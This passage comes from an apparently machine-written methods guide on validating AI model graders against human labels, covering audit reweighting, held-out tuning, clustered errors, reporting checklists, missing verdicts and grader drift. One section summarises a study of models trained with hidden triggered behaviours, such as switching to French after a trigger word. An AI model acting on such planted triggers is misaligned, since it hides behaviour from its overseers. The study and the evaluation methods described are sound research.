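An evaluator can also sample by the grader's verdict, for instance by labelling 100 flagged responses and 100 unflagged ones. This finds rare harmful responses, but nearly all of them are ones the grader has already caught. At a base rate of 5%, the example grader flags 8.5% of responses. About 44 of the 100 flagged responses would be harmful, but only one or two of the 100 unflagged ones. Each unflagged response in the sample represents about eleven times as many responses as a flagged one, so a single missed response changes the estimated sensitivity a lot. The estimate is 100% if people find no missed responses, 80% if they find one and 67% if they find two.

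For this grader, the equal split estimates sensitivity slightly less precisely than a random sample of 200 does, with a standard error of about 16 points rather than 14. It estimates the share of flags that are correct much more precisely, with a standard error of 5 points rather than 12. A team that mainly worries about missed harm should use more of its labels on unflagged responses, and could draw extra responses from categories where harm is likely.

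The text-to-SQL study reports kappa separately for two samples. One contained the 234 items that the grader in use had flagged, where its known failures were concentrated. The other contained 200 items chosen uniformly at random, which is closer to normal use. Pooling the samples would have produced a kappa for a mixture of items that does not occur in practice.

### Reweighting the LongDS-Bench audit

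To check the model grader in *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 225 answers that it had passed and 225 that it had failed. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decides whether AI agents' answers to 2,225 questions across 68 long data-analysis tasks are consistent with reference answers. Three people each judged 150 of the sampled answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. They disagreed with 22 of the passes and 9 of the fails.

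| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 203 | 22 | 225 |
| **Grader: fail** | 9 | 216 | 225 |

These counts come from the paper's text. The rows of its table add up to 229 passes and 221 fails, but the results below are almost the same with either set of counts.

The team reports 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.86. Dividing 203 by the 212 answers that people called correct gives 96%, but this would be the grader's sensitivity only if the grader passed half of all answers, as it did in the audit.

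Suppose it passes 20% instead. Of 1,000 answers, it passes 200 and fails 800. The audit suggests that 203/225 of the passes are correct, which is about 180 answers, and that 9/225 of the fails are also correct, which is 32. The grader has then passed 180 of 212 correct answers, so its sensitivity is 85%. In general, if the grader passes a share a of all outputs, and people accept a share c₁ of its passes and c₀ of its fails,

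sensitivity = a × c₁ / [ a × c₁ + (1 − a) × c₀ ]

After reweighting, sensitivity falls by 11 points, but agreement and kappa change little, with agreement rising to 95% and kappa falling to 0.84. The new sensitivity estimate is also less certain than you would expect from a sample of 450, because it depends heavily on nine disagreements. The interval for 9 out of 225 runs from 2% to 7%, and that uncertainty alone means sensitivity could be anywhere from about 75% to 91%.

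The benchmark's actual pass rate averaged about 41% across the five models that Xu and colleagues tested, which is higher than 20%. At that rate, the reweighted sensitivity is 94%. But GPT-5.4's pass rate on the sports tasks was only 10.5%. If the grader made errors at the same rates there, its sensitivity would be just over 70%. The audit also took equal numbers of answers from each model and subject area, so a full reweighting would also weight the models and subject areas by their real shares.

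A separate check in the same study is relevant to whether raters should see the verdict. Xu and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to classify why answers had failed. People who classified 200 failures without seeing Codex's label agreed with it 81.5% of the time. For another 200, people saw the label with its supporting evidence and judged whether it was appropriate, and they agreed with it 89% of the time. The two samples differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the team deliberately included borderline cases in the second, which should have lowered agreement.

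### Separating tuning items from test items

A grader looks more accurate on the items a team used to adjust the grader's prompt than on other items, because the new prompt also fits any odd cases and labelling mistakes in the items used.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) shows how much agreement can differ between the items used to tune a prompt and new items. Its graders judged whether text was faithful to the data it described. The researchers labelled 540 items and repeatedly adjusted the prompt using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the grader, then tested on 108 other items. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350. With the same prompt, Kimi's went from 0.712 to 0.711, and the researchers chose it as their main grader. Chance could explain part of DeepSeek's fall, since there were only 108 test items, but DeepSeek was also the grader used for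 tuning.

Automatic tuning needs the same separation. *AutoRefine* (2026) adjusts the prompt of a grader that checks code changes written by an AI agent. In each round, the grader judges 125 to 127 training items, and Claude Opus 4.7 reads every disagreement with the labels and proposes edits. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a reason to pass one, so that the grader doesn't drift towards rejecting everything. After at most five rounds, *AutoRefine* keeps the prompt that does best on a separate validation set and tests it on a third set. The validation set can't also serve as the test, because the chosen prompt may have done best on it partly by chance.

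The same problem arises when a team picks the best of several graders. Suppose ten graders each have a true agreement rate of 90% and make unrelated errors. On 100 items, the best of them will score about 94% on average. A team that publishes this score overstates the grader's agreement rate by about four points. It can estimate the overstatement by testing the chosen grader on new items.

Arawjo allows two responses when a grader is too weak. Researchers can drop its scores and analyse the human labels alone, or they can improve the grader and check it again on separate held-out items. The second option rules out adjusting the prompt and measuring again on the same labels, which is tempting after a disappointing test.

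### Why related outputs count for less than their number

The intervals above assume that each item tells the evaluator something new. Ten responses to one prompt may not, because a grader that misreads one of them will probably misread the others. The usual correction is the design effect, which survey researchers developed for samples drawn in groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of items = n / design effect

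Here m is the average number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Every item counts fully when ρ = 0, and each group counts as one item when ρ = 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that benchmark builders often generate many prompts from a modest number of templates, so the items are grouped even when no prompt is repeated.

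Several responses to the same prompt can carry much less information than the same number of independent responses. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 responses, 20 per prompt, about which people language models mention by name. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation that matters for a grader is in whether it matches the human labels on responses to the same prompt, and this may be higher or lower than the correlation in the models' answers.

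Suppose the 200 responses in the example came from 20 prompts, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.25 within each prompt. They would give about as much information as 62 independent responses, and the margin on agreement would grow from 4 to 7 points. If the 40 harmful responses came from only five prompts, the margin on sensitivity would grow from 13 to 22 points.

Several raters per item create the same problem. The 180 comparisons in the first validation by Huang and colleagues rest on only 90 replies. The published percentages imply that the grader matched both raters on 73 replies, one on 10 and neither on 7. The correlation between the two comparisons on each reply is therefore 0.52 and the design effect is 1.52, so the 180 comparisons are worth about 118 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that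 intervals widen by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which makes them about 23% wider here.

An evaluator with the individual results doesn't need to assume a correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error, which can be applied to agreement by scoring each match as 1 and each mismatch as 0:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

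The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group, and s̄ is the average score. Another option is to resample whole groups many times and recalculate the figure each time. Xu and colleagues resampled whole tasks when they compared accuracy across question types. Their grader audit would also benefit from this, since its 75 sports answers came from only three tasks.

When all the labelled outputs come from one model, no such formula can estimate how well the grader handles other models' outputs. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' memory, checked its grader on 300 GPT-5.2 answers, 50 from each of six subsets, and found 92.67% agreement. The ordinary confidence interval, 89% to 95%, applies only to GPT-5.2's answers.

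### Validating the label that enters the score

The evaluator may combine a grader's verdicts before calculating the score. Suppose an evaluation counts a prompt as a success if any of five responses shows a certain behaviour. If the grader has a specificity of 95% on single responses and its errors are independent, it will wrongly count as successes 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of prompts for which no response shows the behaviour. People who check only single responses will miss this higher error rate, which is the one that affects the published score.

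In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained models to describe hidden behaviours that earlier training had given them, such as switching to French after a trigger word. They compared their method, SAR, with an older one called IA. One grader decided whether a response described the true behaviour. If it didn't, a second grader extracted the main claim and sorted the response into categories, including one for made-up behaviours.

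The two researchers validated the final label on each response because it could be wrong even when most of the smaller decisions behind it were right. For the first grader, they sampled 173 responses, with up to seven for each combination of behaviour, method and verdict. Four people and two AI models rated them. The grader's kappa with the raters' majority verdict was 0.53, and the human raters confirmed only 64% of its positive verdicts.

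Kutsyk and Zieliński don't report accuracy on this sample, since it would mostly reflect how many responses they chose from each group. Instead they reweighted the results. If the grader gives a positive verdict to a share j of all responses, and raters say "yes" to a share q₁ of those and q₀ of the rest, the corrected rate is

j × q₁ + (1 − j) × q₀

The correction kept the order of the two methods in six of seven settings. In the seventh, where the hidden behaviour involved German nationalism, it raised SAR from 3% to 40% and IA from 9% to 15%, reversing their order. These changes rest on about seven sampled responses for each grader verdict. The grader had rejected 97% of SAR's responses, so each sampled rejection that all the raters accepted would add about 14 points.

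According to the graders' labels, SAR halved the rate of made-up behaviours, from 59% to 29%. After correction, the older method's rate was 1.3 to 1.7 times SAR's, depending on which raters were used. The correction was based on rechecking only the second grader's sorting, and it assumed that the first grader's rejections were correct.

The validation also did not extend to the paper's headline figure, which counts a prompt as a success if any of its five responses matches. The raters judged single responses, and the researchers did not recompute the prompt-level score from those ratings. Labelling all five responses for a sample of prompts would have tested that score directly.

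### Choosing the number of human reviews in advance

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (May 2026), Kim objects to the common practice of checking agreement on a convenient set of items and then discarding the human labels. Kim proposes a two-stage design, similar to prediction-powered inference, in which the grader scores all N outputs and humans review a random sample of n.

The evaluator begins with n*, the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a grader. If R² is the squared correlation between grader-based predictions and human ratings, the number of reviews needed is

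n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

This is the relation behind Arawjo's effective sample size, solved for n, the number of human labels. For a target of n* = 200, an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 graded outputs, 65 labels are enough. Grading more outputs reduces the number of labels needed by less and less, because n can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. The example grader's R² is 0.51 at a base rate of 20% and 0.30 at 5%, so the same target would take 104 and 145 labels, respectively.

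The design also allows different review rates for different groups. In Kim's example, the grader predicts human ratings well in one group of 500 outputs (R² = 0.8) and poorly in another (R² = 0.3). The design with the fewest reviews covers 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so varying the rates saves about seven reviews. Kim compares the 94 with a design that needs 195, which overstates the saving because that design reviews far too many outputs from the first group. Across the cases Kim examined, varying the rates saved at most 12.9% of the reviews needed with equal rates.

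The main risk is that a small pilot study overestimates R². If the pilot gives 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, the 65 reviews will be equivalent to about 106 reviews instead of 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R² or trying several values.

The formula gives the number of reviews needed to estimate the average score precisely, not to measure the grader's errors. At a base rate of 5%, only about seven of the 145 reviews needed would be of harmful responses. The 145 reviews are enough to estimate the overall rate of harm at the chosen precision, but seven harmful responses are far too few to estimate sensitivity.

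### Metric Match and the risks of selecting items

With very few labels, a random sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, try to avoid such samples by using other models as stand-ins for people. Their method, published in June 2026, works as follows:

1. Several other models score every item, as does the grader.
2. The evaluator calculates how well the grader agrees with those models on the full set.
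3. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label, and keeps the one where agreement between the models is closest to the full-set figure.
4. People label that subset, and the evaluator calculates the grader's agreement with them.

The team tested the method with five graders on 15 sets of human ratings, using 300 items from each and budgets of 5 to 50 labels. They used it to estimate Krippendorff's alpha, two rank correlations and the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely numerical ratings match. On average, the estimates were 18.7% closer to the full-set value than those from random samples, with gains ranging from 9.1% for alpha to 26.7% for the intraclass correlation. The method also needed 32.5% fewer labels on average for the same error. In one medical example, 25 labels chosen by the method gave as good an estimate as 50 random ones, which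 saves $1,041.67 if each label takes an expert five minutes at $500 an hour.

Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but each average covered 40 trials. A real team gets only one trial, and in single trials Metric Match beat random selection 53.8% of the time. At 50 labels, its single-trial win rate was between 46.5% and 52.8%, depending on the statistic, so most of the benefit comes when there are very few labels.

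The method works only if a subset that is typical of how the models agree with each other is also typical of how the grader agrees with people. Unell and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails on the datasets where their method did worse than random selection. Errors that the models share could make it fail. For example, if all the models overlook the same kind of harm, their scores won't show that a subset contains too little of it.

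Unell and colleagues accept some bias in their estimates in exchange for a smaller average error. Because the program chooses the subset based on its scores, confidence intervals for random samples no longer strictly apply, and the labels don't meet the random-sampling condition of prediction-powered inference. Unell and colleagues also didn't test any measure of sensitivity to a rare class. The method therefore suits an early check, where a team has 10 or 20 expert labels and wants to know whether a grader is worth developing. The team should draw a new random sample to estimate the agreement rate it publishes.

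## What to publish with a model-graded result

Anyone who publishes a model-graded score should also report how often the grader agreed with people, the number of labelled items, and the statistic used to measure agreement. Without the agreement figure, readers who see "8.5% of responses were harmful" will probably assume that people would have said the same, although in the running example the true figure is 5%. Without the number of items, they will trust 10 matches out of 11 as much as 182 out of 200. If the statistic isn't named, they may take "agreement: 0.71" to mean that the grader is wrong on 29% of items, when 0.71 is the kappa of a grader that is wrong on 9%.

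### Why the statistic needs a name

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compares situation reports written by professionals with ones that models wrote from social-media posts. Humanitarian organisations use these dated documents to coordinate the response to a disaster. Graders checked the reports for 15 kinds of information, such as casualties and funding, and marked each kind as present, partial or absent. Four graders scored the reports on Cyclone Idai, and two of them also scored the reports on four other disasters. To validate the graders, Kumar labelled 100 of these items from the Idai reports without seeing any verdicts. Half the items came from professional reports and half from machine-written ones.

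Kumar's plan, written before the labelling, required "agreement" of at least 0.7 but named no statistic. The scoring code applied the threshold to the agreement rate, while some of the notes applied it to kappa, so Kumar reported both.

| Grader | Items with a verdict | Agreement rate | Kappa | Weighted kappa, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 79% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 83% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
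| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90 | 86% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 91% | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All four graders pass the agreement rate test, two pass the weighted kappa test, and only Gemini passes the ordinary kappa test. The agreement rate test was easy because 72 of the 100 items had the same human label. A grader that gave every item that label would have passed with 72% agreement and a kappa of zero.

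The agreement rate can also make a grader look worse than kappa does. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), one grader used a five-level scale and matched the combined label of five experts on 66.7% of items. Its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.84, because quadratic weighting counts a miss by one level as a small error. Readers who saw only one of these figures would get a very different impression of the grader depending on which one it was.

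### The rest of the list

The three core figures still leave room for several mistakes, and each of the items below prevents one of them.

Readers will take an agreement rate as more exact than it is if it has no confidence interval. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models clarify vague or inconsistent requests in computational science, validated its graders on 80 cases. On one of its main metrics, the match rate was 71.2% and kappa was 0.47. With so few cases, the interval for that match rate runs from about 61% to 80%. The paper prints intervals beside its kappas. It also uses the metrics with the weakest agreement only as secondary diagnostics, which is a sensible response to a validation result.

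Readers also need the error table, since they can't tell from the agreement rate whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a grader that checks fields such as the title or identifier in AI-generated references. It agreed with a human annotator on 419 of 521 fields (80.4%, kappa 0.67). In the published table, the grader put 158 fields in category F, compared with the annotator's 112, and used the milder category P less often, a pattern the paper calls conservative. Two of the nine kinds of field cause much of the disagreement, and without them kappa is 0.84. One is the document identifier, where the annotator accepted a preprint and its published version as the same work and the grader did not.

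The same paper reports that replacing the grader's labels with human ones on the 521 fields changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Simple text matching settles 94.1% of all fields, so the grader labels only the other 5.9%. A reader who saw only the kappa of 0.67 might have dismissed the result, even though it hardly depends on the grader.

If an evaluation compares groups, it should report agreement separately for each group. In Kumar's study, GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa was 0.76 on items from professional reports and 0.47 on items from machine-written ones, while Gemini's was 0.86 and 0.73. These differences matter because Kumar uses the graders to compare these two kinds of report, and the two graders rank them differently. Gemini scored the best set of machine-written Idai reports slightly above the professional ones (0.827 against 0.821, a difference well within chance),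 while Luna scored the professional reports higher (0.845 against 0.819).

Chance could explain Luna's 0.29 fall in kappa. Each kappa comes from about 50 items, and a rough calculation gives the fall a margin of error of about 0.33 in either direction. Agreement also doesn't always fall this much on machine-written text. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), which compares how people and models cite research, reports a kappa of 0.60 on human-written sentences and 0.51 on machine-written ones. The people agreed with each other equally well on both.

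Reporting human–human agreement lets readers judge each grader against how well people agree on the same task. In the study of scientific laws, the grader that checked validity had a kappa of 0.82, while pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The grader that checked for memorised answers had a kappa of 0.77, while pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The validity grader was therefore at the bottom of the human range despite its higher kappa, and the other grader was near the middle. The paper also gives the graders' kappa with each expert separately, from 0.66 to 0.88, which is the fairer comparison with pairs of experts.

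Readers will usually assume that the labelled items are typical of the evaluation unless the report explains how the team chose them. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a study of policy summaries, checked its grader in two ways. In one check, two people scored randomly chosen cases. In the other, a policy expert judged whether each of ten summaries was good or bad. These were the five that the grader had ranked highest and the five it had ranked lowest. Even a weak grader should do well on such extremes, so the second check gives little evidence of how well the grader judges the summaries in between.

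Describing the raters matters for a similar reason. Kumar alone labelled the situation reports, and had also approved the list of 15 kinds of information. The paper acknowledges that the graders might agree less with independent practitioners. Because Kumar was the only rater, the graders' agreement with Kumar also can't be compared with agreement between humans.

Readers need the grader's model version, settings, prompt and parsing code to know which grader the agreement figures describe. Chehbouni and colleagues note that some studies name only "ChatGPT" or print only part of the prompt, so nobody can repeat the grading. Even a precise name may not be enough, because a provider can change the model behind it. Kumar used DeepSeek models to write the reports, and one of them was also a grader. DeepSeek offered no permanent version names for these models, so Kumar recorded the days they wrote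 the reports and the dates of the updates then in use. If the labelling and grading are dated, later readers can see whether the provider has changed the model since.

### When the grader returns no verdict

Qwen returned no usable verdict on 10 of Kumar's 100 labelled items, and the 86% agreement rate in the table excludes them. Counting them as mismatches lowers the rate to 77% and moves Qwen from second place to last, behind DeepSeek at 79%.

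Qwen failed to return 159 of 2,370 verdicts (6.7%) across all the Idai reports, and the missing verdicts were unevenly spread. On the item about a report's date and issuing organisation, it returned no verdict for 28 of 56 professional reports but only 3 of 102 machine-written ones. Its comparison of the two kinds of report on this item is therefore based on half the professional reports and nearly all the machine-written ones. Kumar recommends that anyone who runs an evaluation publish each grader's rate of missing verdicts.

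*SciIntBench* (2026) is a good test of the whole list because it already reports so much. The benchmark measures whether models keep to research integrity norms when requests are worded to get around them. Its two graders are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 responses with the graders' rubric, and the paper states how the researchers balanced the sample across models, subjects and kinds of request. It gives the agreement rate, the number of items and kappa for each grader, along with human–human agreement and the number of valid verdicts. It also breaks agreement down by the wording of the request, and agreement was lowest for requests with a hidden purpose.

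Three of the 1,000 responses were failed outputs from the models under test, which left 997 to label. GPT-5.5 returned a valid verdict on all 997 and agreed with the human consensus on 90.8%. Claude returned 973 valid verdicts and agreed on 91.5% of those. The table shows how different treatments of the 24 missing verdicts affect this comparison, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

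| Treatment of missing verdicts | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out for each grader | 905 of 997 (90.8%) | 890 of 973 (91.5%) |
| Count them as mismatches | 905 of 997 (90.8%) | 890 of 997 (89.3%) |
| Use only items that both graders scored | Between 881 and 905 of 973 (90.5% to 93.0%) | 890 of 973 (91.5%) |

Claude is ahead in the first row and GPT-5.5 in the second. The third row would be the fairest test of which grader judges better when it gives a verdict, but the totals aren't enough to show which is ahead there. GPT-5.5 would be ahead if it matched people on fewer than 15 of the 24 items that Claude gave no verdict on, which could happen if those items were unusually hard. Each rate also has a margin of error of about two points, so the order in the first two rows is uncertain too.

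Whether the agreement rate should include responses with no valid verdict from the grader depends on how the evaluation handles them. If the team leaves them out of the score, the report should give the agreement rate on valid verdicts, since only those responses count, and say how many verdicts are missing. If the software treats a missing verdict as "not harmful", the agreement rate should include it, because it can be wrong like any other verdict.

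Missing verdicts can also be more common in the evaluation than in the labelled sample. In *SciIntBench*, Claude gave no valid verdict on 4.5% of the 21,600 responses, compared with 2.4% of the sample. If it still agreed with people on 91.5% of its valid verdicts, it would match them on about 87% of all responses.

Two other figures in the paper are easy to misread without their labels. The graders agreed with each other, not with people, on 96.3% of the responses they both scored. The three people were unanimous on 88.3% of the labelled responses, but unanimity among three is harder to reach than agreement between two, so this figure can make both graders look better by comparison. If the remaining responses all split two to one, an average pair of people agreed on about 92%.

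### Official guidance and published checklists

The main official guidance is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. It advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements "on a representative sample" and calls this one of the most important differences from human grading. It also advises them to check the grader for bias and keep its logs, model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring settings. It suggests considering several graders or prediction-powered inference.

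The guidance gives no sample size, agreement statistic or threshold. A team that checked 20 typical responses and found 17 matches could claim to have followed it, although the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from 64% to 95%. A representative sample may also contain hardly any of the rare responses that matter most.

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a 24 July page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out red-team tests and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An evaluation of how often a chatbot gives harmful replies would probably count as a propensity evaluation.

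For more detail, the Network refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US standards agency. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March. The Network's guidance still links to that draft. The draft's practices are voluntary, and one of its three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. NIST asked for comments on which practices are established and which are still emerging, so the draft is better read as a proposal than as a settled standard.

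Researchers have written more specific checklists. *LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, contains 45 questions for people who use model graders. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) ends with a shorter checklist, mainly for evaluations in languages other than English. The table compares both with the Network's guidance. A dash means the item is absent.

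| Item | LLJ Cards | Multilingual checklist | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Metrics, benchmarks and baselines used to evaluate the grader | Human evaluation and validation in every language | Validation against human judgements |
| Number of labelled items | – | – | – |
| Interval | Statistical analysis where appropriate | For every language | For evaluation results in general |
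| Breakdown of errors | Non-aggregated results | Results by language | – |
| Human–human agreement | – | Whether the team allowed for disagreement | – |
| Choice of items | How the team made the test set, and whether it includes hard cases | Some items in every language | Representative sample |
| Raters | Background of the research team | Selection, language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest | – |
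| Grader version and prompt | Version, settings and final prompt | – | Version, provider, settings and prompt templates |
| Missing verdicts | How the team turns raw output into a score | – | – |
| Date | Date of access, and plans to re-evaluate the grader | – | – |

*LLJ Cards* covers the grader best and the multilingual checklist covers the raters best, so a team could combine them. Neither includes a direct question about the number of labelled items, even though every agreement figure depends on it. Chehbouni and colleagues also recommend a test set that mixes random items with hard ones. This helps a team find weaknesses, but the report should then give separate figures for the random and hard items.

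The multilingual checklist includes a question on whether the team validated the grader in each language, because a general claim of validation can hide the fact that some languages were not checked. Its survey describes a grader of dialogue coherence in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. The developers had compared the grader with human ratings only in English, which readers of the French results could not have known from a statement that the grader had been validated.

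### How often researchers validate their graders

The largest count comes from *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which covers text-generation papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used several language models to extract details from 14,171 papers and kept 3,334 for analysis. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of these papers used model graders. By 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation.

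Of the 679 papers that used a model grader, 254 (37.4%) explicitly compared it with human judgements. The paper's summary gives a much lower figure, "fewer than 8%", because it is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no model grader. In 2025, 16% of all papers made this comparison, or about a third of those that used a model grader.

These counts come from a model's reading of the papers, so they need validation too. Nine researchers checked 90 papers and agreed with the model 88.9% of the time on whether a paper contained a comparison with people. The model had read the 433 papers that used both graders and human evaluation. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, and all in one direction, the true number of papers with a comparison could be as low as 206 or as high as 302, or 30% to 44% of the papers that used graders. Even at the high end, most papers that used graders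 published no comparison.

Many of these papers could have included the comparison with little extra work. Of the 179 that used both methods but did not compare them, 76.3% had people and the grader assess at least one of the same criteria. People and the grader may not always have assessed the same outputs, but the studies already included human evaluation.

Yang and colleagues also collected the agreement figures from 70 papers by hand. Graders correlated fairly well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Validating a grader on overall quality therefore doesn't validate its fluency scores. Yang and colleagues recommend labelling some items for each criterion.

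The multilingual survey found that a higher share of papers, 23 of 33 (70%), compared the grader with human or gold-standard labels. However, it covers far fewer papers and counts any paper that made the comparison in at least one language. Both counts cover research papers, so they don't show how often AI developers publish such comparisons for their own evaluations.

### Cost, confidential items and false assurance

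Most of this list adds nothing to the cost of labels, which is probably the most common objection to publishing it. At $500 an hour and five minutes per item, 200 labels from one expert cost about $8,300. Once a team has the labels, it can calculate the agreement rate, interval, error table and count of missing verdicts in a few minutes, and it already knows its prompt, dates and sampling method. Only human–human agreement requires more labelling, and a second rater can do a random part of the set. A team that can't afford any labels can still write "nobody has compared this grader with people", which is useful to a reader.

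Some evaluations use items that nobody should publish, such as questions about biological weapons. Teams may also keep test questions private because developers may train new models on published ones. These concerns limit what a team can release about the items but hardly affect the figures, because the four counts in an error table don't reveal what any response said. Kumar published the counts behind each grader's scores without quoting or redistributing any of the social-media posts.

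The grader's prompt is harder to publish, since a detailed rubric for a dangerous question may contain the answer. In that case the team can publish the general instructions, give the full prompt a version number and let an outside evaluator inspect it. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgment of the prompt, so the report should name the evaluator and describe what the inspection covered.

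A more serious objection is that a full set of figures can make a weak evaluation look sound. A team could try several statistics, thresholds and subsets and publish the most favourable combination. Kumar's plan left room for this because it specified "agreement" of 0.7 without naming the statistic, although Kumar reported both readings. Teams can prevent selective reporting by writing down the statistic, the sample and any threshold before anyone labels an item, and by reporting later changes.

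Even honestly reported figures can't show that the rubric measures the right thing, so *LLJ Cards* also includes questions about what the criteria miss and what harm a wrong result could cause. Readers still need the agreement rate to tell a bad rubric from a bad grader. A report can reduce the risk of false assurance by putting the grader's worst error next to that rate.

### A model statement

The statement below applies the list to the 200-response example and to the later set of 2,000 responses. The details about the raters, dates and missing verdicts are invented for illustration, and the team would fill in the model's name. A report that includes a corrected score, as this one does, should also include the items on Fiedler's checklist.

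> The grader flagged 170 of 2,000 chatbot responses as harmful (8.5%). It returned no usable verdict on 12 further responses, which the score leaves out. Counting all 12 as harmful would raise the score to 9.0%. The grader returned a usable verdict on all 200 responses in a separate labelled set and agreed with the human reference label on 182 (91%, 95% interval 86% to 94%). Cohen's kappa was 0.71 (0.59 to 0.84). The grader flagged 30 of the 40 responses that people called harmful (sensitivity 75%, 60% to 86%) and 8 of the 160 that they called harmless (specificity 95%, 90% to 97%). Two trained content moderators labelled each response independently, using the grader's rubric and without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 186 responses (93%, kappa 0.78), and a third moderator settled the other 14, also without seeing the verdicts. The grader agreed with a single moderator in 360 of 400 comparisons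 (90%, average kappa 0.68). The 200 responses are a random sample from an earlier test of the same chatbot, with one response per prompt. The team did not use them to develop the grader. If sensitivity and specificity are the same on the 2,000 new responses, the corrected score is 5% (0% to 10%). The grader is [model name and dated version] at temperature 0 with prompt version 3. The appendix contains the prompt, rubric and parsing code. The moderators labelled the responses from 7 to 11 September 2026, and the grader scored both sets on 14 September 2026.

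A chart or abstract has no room for all of this, but one sentence can give the key figures and the grader's main weakness: "The grader agreed with people on 91% of 200 responses (Cohen's kappa 0.71) but missed 10 of the 40 harmful ones."

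## What a fall in agreement shows about the grader

An agreement rate describes a grader at the time of measurement. Suppose the team in the model statement grades its 200 labelled responses again three months later, and the grader now matches human labels on 172 of them instead of 182, a drop in agreement from 91% to 86%. The conclusion that the grader has broken depends on several premises, each of which the team can check.

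### From a fall in agreement to a changed grader

The 200 responses serve here as an anchor set, which means fixed outputs with frozen human labels that the team keeps out of grader development and grades again at intervals. The argument has four premises:

1. The outputs are the same as before.
2. The human labels are the same.
3. The team calculates agreement in the same way.
4. The fall is larger than the grader's ordinary variation from run to run.

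If all four hold, the grader has changed, because nothing else in the calculation could have. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) states this formally. Scores on the anchor set depend only on the stored items, their labels and the current grader, so they don't change even if the product under evaluation gets much better or worse. Since "grader" covers the model, prompt, settings and parsing code, the argument doesn't show which of these changed.

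Calling the grader broken takes a further premise, namely that the frozen labels are still the right standard.

A checksum, which changes if anyone alters a file, can confirm that the outputs and labels haven't changed. Counting items isn't enough. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of search methods, lists among its mistakes having called two sets identical because both had 146 members. Saved outputs can also be shorter than the originals. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, the software cut answers to between 200 and 500 characters when it saved them. If a grader first received the full answers, regrading from such a log would give it different text.

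How agreement is calculated matters most when verdicts are missing. Suppose a new version of the grader refuses to judge 10 of the 30 harmful responses it used to flag correctly, and grades everything else as before. If the team leaves refusals out, agreement is 172 of 190, or 90.5%, and seems almost unchanged. If the team counts refusals as mismatches, agreement is 86%. Switching rules between runs could therefore create or hide a fall in agreement.

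The team can compare the two runs item by item to judge whether a fall exceeds ordinary variation. A net loss of 10 matches could mean that the grader lost 14 and gained 4. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the grader lost 30 matches and gained 20, agreement would fall by the same five points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time. The team needs the individual verdicts from the first run to make this comparison. Running the grader twice at the start also helps, because it shows how much the grader varies when nothing has changed.

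*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) makes both comparisons for models that review research papers. Running the same version again changed the decision on between 0 and 5 papers. Moving from an earlier to a later version of Claude Opus cut the share of accepted papers by 52 percentage points on 183 submissions, and changing the Gemini version cut it by 53 points on 60. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Run-to-run variation can't explain falls of that size, so the reviewing models must have changed. But falls in acceptances don't show whether the models moved away from human judgement.

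### How graders change

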